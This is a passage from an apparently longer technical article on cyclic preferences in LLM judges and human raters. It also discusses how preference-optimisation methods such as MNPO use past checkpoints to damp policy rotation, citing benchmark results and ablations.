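| Judge | Material | Trios that form a cycle |
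|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval answers | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | AlpacaEval answers | 21–23% |
| GPT-4o | Long-form answers | 4.7% |
| Llama 4 | Long-form answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Long-form answers | 15.3% |
| Coin toss (calculated) | Any | 25% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts form cycles about as often as random choices would. Xu and colleagues found that on more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of its three verdicts, so position bias probably causes most of its cycles.

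GPT-4 Turbo still produced some cycles on instructions where swapping the order of the responses changed none of its verdicts. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles. Giving it a checklist of criteria slightly reduced the number of cycles.

Random noise in individual verdicts does not make a policy rotate. The exact update depends on the probability that one response beats another, so three equally good responses do not form a cycle, even if one set of random verdicts does. A judge that makes arbitrary choices and repeats them consistently can still cause rotation, because training would treat those choices as real preferences.

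But noise does not explain every inconsistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs drawn from 50 items of the same kind, in both orders and with four wordings. The models violated strong stochastic transitivity more often than any single score per item with random noise could explain, even with wording and order held fixed.

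The paper also gives an example of an actual cycle. When asked whom a runaway car should sacrifice, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. But most of the evidence concerns the strong condition, which MPO and Nash-MD also violate without forming a cycle, so it does not show how often cycles occur.

Few studies have directly measured cycles in people's choices between chatbot answers. The same paper fitted a mixture of rankings to crowdsourced human answers to the car dilemmas and found the equivalent of about 2.6 equally common rankings. Averaging over several rankings can create a cycle but doesn't always.

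People are also inconsistent with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They made the same choice in 73.9% of cases where they had first called one answer much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

That much noise can look like cyclic preferences. If every choice matches a person's stable preference with the same probability, 68% agreement implies that this probability is 80%. Someone with a consistent ranking would then appear to have a cycle in 16% of trios, slightly above the highest rate in *LFQA-HP-1M*. A study of human cycles would therefore have to repeat each comparison many times.

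Developers of reward models often treat cycles as errors to remove. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, acknowledges that human preferences are often intransitive. Its data pipeline corrects or down-weights labels when they form cycles that contradict a trusted reward model. The final model gives each response a single score, which removes any remaining cycles.

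### Training with past checkpoints

If later models do return to old weaknesses, one remedy is to keep old models as opponents in training. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), a different team from SPPO's, argue in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* that training against a single opponent causes oscillation and narrow exploration. Their method, MNPO, treats several past checkpoints as additional players.

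In the language-model program, these players do not supply any responses. The current policy writes both answers to each prompt, and the oracle labels them. The past models enter only through the loss, which trains

log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] towards Σ λ_j · log[π_{t−j}(y_w)/π_{t−j}(y_l)] + a target margin

The sum runs over the current model (j = 0) and the past models, each weighted by λ_j. When the weights add up to one, this is equivalent to using a geometric mixture of these models as the reference, much like Fu and Xue's merged reference. The program never measures a win rate against an old checkpoint.

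Such a reference would slow a rotation without stopping it. Suppose an exact update starts from a mixture with weight 1 − w on the current policy and w on the previous one. Near the Nash policy of a cyclic game, and for small steps, it multiplies the squared size of a deviation by about

1 + (1 − w)/(1 + w)³ · (ηω)²

With w = ½, the outward spiral grows about a seventh as fast per update as with w = 0. Replaying old win rates, as DNO does with old pairs, instead speeds up the spiral in the same kind of calculation. The theorem for MNPO, like the one for plain mirror descent, covers only the average iterate.

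Wu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it, a 9-billion-parameter chat model, for three rounds, with new prompts in each. A reward model supplied the labels, so the oracle's preferences had no cycle to damp. With GPT-5-mini as judge, MNPO had a length-controlled win rate of 57.3% on AlpacaEval, against 56.1% for INPO. On Arena-Hard, MNPO scored 52.3% and INPO 48.0%.

The size of the AlpacaEval lead depends on the judge. In repeated runs it averaged 1.0 point with GPT-5-mini, 1.4 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with GPT-4 Turbo. The untrained starting model's scores also vary across these runs, so the runs probably repeat only the evaluation and don't measure variation between training runs. Wu and colleagues also tried six values for each of two weights on past models, but ran INPO with its published settings.

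An ablation varied the number of players, counting the model in training as one. With one player, the loss contains no past model, and with two, it contains only the policy as it was at the start of the round.

| Players | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval LC win rate | 53.3% | 54.3% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The second player adds 1.0 of the 4.1 points gained in total, the third adds 2.9, and the fourth only 0.15. The fourth may add so little partly because a three-round run has few past models. Only the starting model is available in round one, and there are not enough past models for four players until round three.

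The third player could help by preventing forgetting, since including an older model in the reference makes the policy less likely to lose that model's strengths. But in round two the older model is the starting model, so the third player works like INPO's fixed reference and may only keep the policy from drifting too far or exploiting the reward model. Either effect could explain the gain of 2.9 points from two players to three.

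Matches between checkpoints on the first round's prompts could test for forgetting, as with replay in DNO. Wu and colleagues instead compare final models from different methods, so they do not show that the two-player model had forgotten anything.
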